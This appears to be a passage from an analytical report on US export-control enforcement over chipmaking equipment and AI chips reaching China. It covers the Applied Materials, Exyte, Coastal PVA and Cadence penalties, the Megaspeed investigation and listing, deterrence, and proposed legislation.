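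No judge has ruled on any of this. Applied admitted the conduct and gave up its right to a hearing, so the order is good evidence of how BIS reads the rules but not of how a court would.

The dispute was over the law, and BIS did not accuse Applied of concealing who the buyer was. The company had sought more than 100 licences from BIS to supply SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) says BIS found evidence of "active evasion", but the order attributes the dual-build plan to a misunderstanding of the rules. The emails are strong evidence that Applied designed the route to keep selling to SMIC without waiting for licences, but much weaker evidence that anyone at the company thought it was illegal.

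That difference would have mattered in a criminal case, which requires proof of wilfulness. Applied Materials (2026) announced that the Justice Department and the SEC had closed their investigations without action. Neither agency's reasons are public.

### How BIS reached $252,500,300

The law allows a civil penalty for each violation of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Every implanter was worth over $1 million, so the second limit applied to all of them:

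| | Value |
|---|---|
| 54 completed reexports | $118,450,150 |
| 2 attempted reexports, at $3,900,000 each | $7,800,000 |
| Total | $126,250,150 |
| Maximum penalty (total × 2) | $252,500,300 |

Under the flat limit alone, 56 violations would have cost Applied at most $21 million.

The estimated values of the two attempted shipments look high, because the completed shipments of the same two models were each worth less than $2.5 million. If BIS had valued the attempts at about $2 million each, the maximum would have been roughly $7.5 million lower.

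BIS charged Applied Materials the full amount. Mondaq calls this uncommon, because most companies that settle get a reduction for mitigating circumstances. Fisher-Owens thinks BIS was signalling that it will seek high penalties where there is no real mitigation, and that it believes large companies take little notice of small penalties. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) calls the penalty the second-highest BIS has ever imposed and says the compliance staff and senior executives responsible have left the company.

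Applied must also audit its China-related equipment exports for 2026 and 2027. BIS imposed but suspended a three-year denial of Applied's export privileges, which takes effect only if the company fails to pay or to complete the audits.

The order doesn't require SMIC to return anything, but it may make the machines harder to maintain, because US rules generally forbid people from servicing an item they know was exported illegally.

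### Flowmeters, brushes and design software

A much smaller case involved goods transferred within China. In 2021 and 2022, a Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs, arranged for local suppliers to provide 884 items to SMIC Beijing. Most were flowmeters and pressure transmitters for a fab under construction, worth about $3,200 each on average. Such goods would not normally need a licence for China, but US rules covered them and SMIC Beijing was on the Entity List, so even moving them within the country required one.

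According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the subsidiary knew that SMIC Beijing was the user but did not realise that the rules applied to purchases from Chinese distributors. Exyte discovered the problem, reported it to BIS and paid $1.5 million, about a quarter of the maximum penalty. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke stresses that BIS imposed the penalty even though Exyte had come forward and the goods were low-tech. The case shows that some of a fab's American equipment will never appear in import records under the fab's name.

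Coastal PVA, a Californian company, sold brushes for chipmaking to SMIC's Beijing and North China subsidiaries, both directly and through distributors. Kharon reports that Coastal had no formal export-compliance procedures and that a senior executive told BIS the company had not known the sales were prohibited. Coastal paid more than $1.5 million.

The case against Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, shows what evidence of knowledge can look like. Its customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university rather than a fab. *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes at least 59 exports through an alias, Central South CAD Center.

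Cadence's export-control officer emailed staff in February 2015, on the day BIS listed the university, to warn that sales to it would need licences. That May, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". A search of the company's English-language records could therefore have missed the university. Employees of the Chinese subsidiary installed hardware on the university's campus and hid the real customer from Cadence's compliance staff.

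Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) imposed a separate civil penalty of $95 million. The Bureau and prosecutors credited part of their penalties against each other's. The unlawful sales were worth $45.3 million (Bacic, 2025).

| Company | Value of goods | Total paid | Ratio | Did officials allege concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
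| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 | No, it reported itself |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | No |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | Over $140 million | 3.1 | Yes |

The ratios suggest that reporting a violation benefits a company greatly, and so does the Justice Department's 2026 decision not to prosecute the German company Bosch over exports to Huawei. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch cooperated, agreed to pay $36 million, and was the first company to avoid prosecution under a new policy.

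### Megaspeed

In the Applied case, officials knew where the machines had gone and had to determine what the law required. With Megaspeed, the main difficulty is establishing where the chips went and who controls the company. Megaspeed runs data centres and is not known to have supplied a fab.

The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, the executive who had helped set it up. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation,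 and the departments announced no charges in their statement, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Prosecutors could try to prove a violation by showing either that restricted chips went on to China without a licence or that Megaspeed itself was ultimately Chinese. The first would require evidence such as serial numbers, shipping records or testimony. If Megaspeed was ultimately Chinese, the sale could be a violation even if the servers never left Malaysia. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever the company is, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026).

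The second approach makes ownership records as important as shipping records. Scripps News reports that Megaspeed began in 2015 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its current name in March 2023. That history does not prove that Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent when it bought the chips.

BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users and will review licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged its entire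 business as collateral for a 2024 loan from Apex. The loan is good evidence that the companies were financially connected, but not that chips were diverted.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to check its compliance. It also says Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba called the listing of Apex an error, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to challenge the listing. Singapore found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences there but barred her from returning. It is still investigating whether others made false declarations about the servers' destinations.

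Chris McGuire, a former White House official, criticized the listing, saying it would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, he said, and BIS left out Footnote 4, a designation that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips made abroad. That appears to be right, but the omission could still matter for less powerful chips.

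### Was BIS too slow?

The Megaspeed listing came about two years after the inquiry opened and 17 months after the inspection. A listing warns the target, so investigators sometimes have good reason to delay it. That reason was weak after June 2025, because agents had already visited the company and questioned its best-known executive. Nvidia's decision to stop selling may have made a listing seem less urgent, but it did not bind other suppliers.

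According to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen". Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, also said other departments had supported the move. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, MeriTalk reports. Bessent has an interest in blaming another department, but critics in both parties make much the same complaint.

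If these accounts are right, the delay had little to do with staffing. More investigators could help BIS inspect data centres and read sales records, but they would not have changed a decision to hold back a listing. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed announcement, and cites a Reuters report that the government had held off listing CXMT and DeepSeek. BIS listed 140 companies in a single month in 2024, so it probably had enough staff to write the rule. The pause in listings largely coincides with the trade truce with Beijing, which seems a more likely explanation.

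The civil cases were slow too. Applied's last completed shipment to SMIC left in June 2022, more than three and a half years before the settlement. The BIS case number ends in "21", which probably means the agency opened its file in 2021. If so, at least 17 of the 54 machines left Korea after that. BIS may not have understood the scheme by then, or may have needed time to work out its legal position.

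The Commerce and Justice departments defend their record by citing 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. They also say monetary penalties in export-control cases are 18 times higher than under the Biden administration. The penalty figure is hard to reconcile with the known cases, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, and 18 times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion. The departments may have compared averages, or a narrower group of cases.

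### Do the penalties deter?

The deterrent effect of a fine of twice the sale price depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company makes $40 in profit on every $100 of illegal sales. The expected fine exceeds that profit only if the chance of paying the $200 is above 20%. Companies that report themselves or have other mitigating circumstances pay less, so for them the chance would have to be higher.

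Applied also had more at stake than the profit on 54 machines. If SMIC's business was worth $1 billion a year at a 30% profit, one year's profit would have exceeded the fine. This estimate overstates the benefit, because Applied could have kept some sales through licences and might have lost only the implanter business. Still, even the maximum penalty may not deter a company that fears losing a major customer for good.

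Losing export privileges is a far greater threat, since Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad. BIS might be reluctant to revoke them, because chipmakers in the United States and allied countries depend on the company's machines. Prosecution or dismissal may do more to deter the individuals who approve shipments.

None of this does much to deter a reseller in China or a shell company that can close before BIS sends a letter. Cutting off their supply is likely to work better than a fine, so most of the burden again falls on the manufacturers.

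### Bills before Congress

Several bills would change what officials have to prove or how they find out about violations. None is known to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

**Chip tracking.** The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One proposed method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because network congestion can delay it. The method could show that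 a chip was no longer where the buyer had promised to keep it, but not who was using it or for what. Nvidia opposes building remote controls into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them, though a location check does not require the ability to switch a chip off.

**Whistleblower rewards.** The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report violations. The SEC already does this for securities fraud, paying 10–30% of what it collects. At those rates, an informant in the Applied case could have received between $25 million and $76 million. Rewards could be particularly useful where the evidence is in internal emails, as it was at Cadence, because no customs record or satellite image would reveal it.

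**Wider equipment bans.** Besides banning servicing, the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. The House Select Committee has recommended going further, with bans that cover all of China instead of named companies. Under a countrywide ban, officials would no longer have to prove which fab received a machine or who backed that fab, only that the machine had gone to China without a licence. The ban would also block many sales to fabs that make only older chips, and foreign toolmakers could take those sales unless their governments adopted the same rule.
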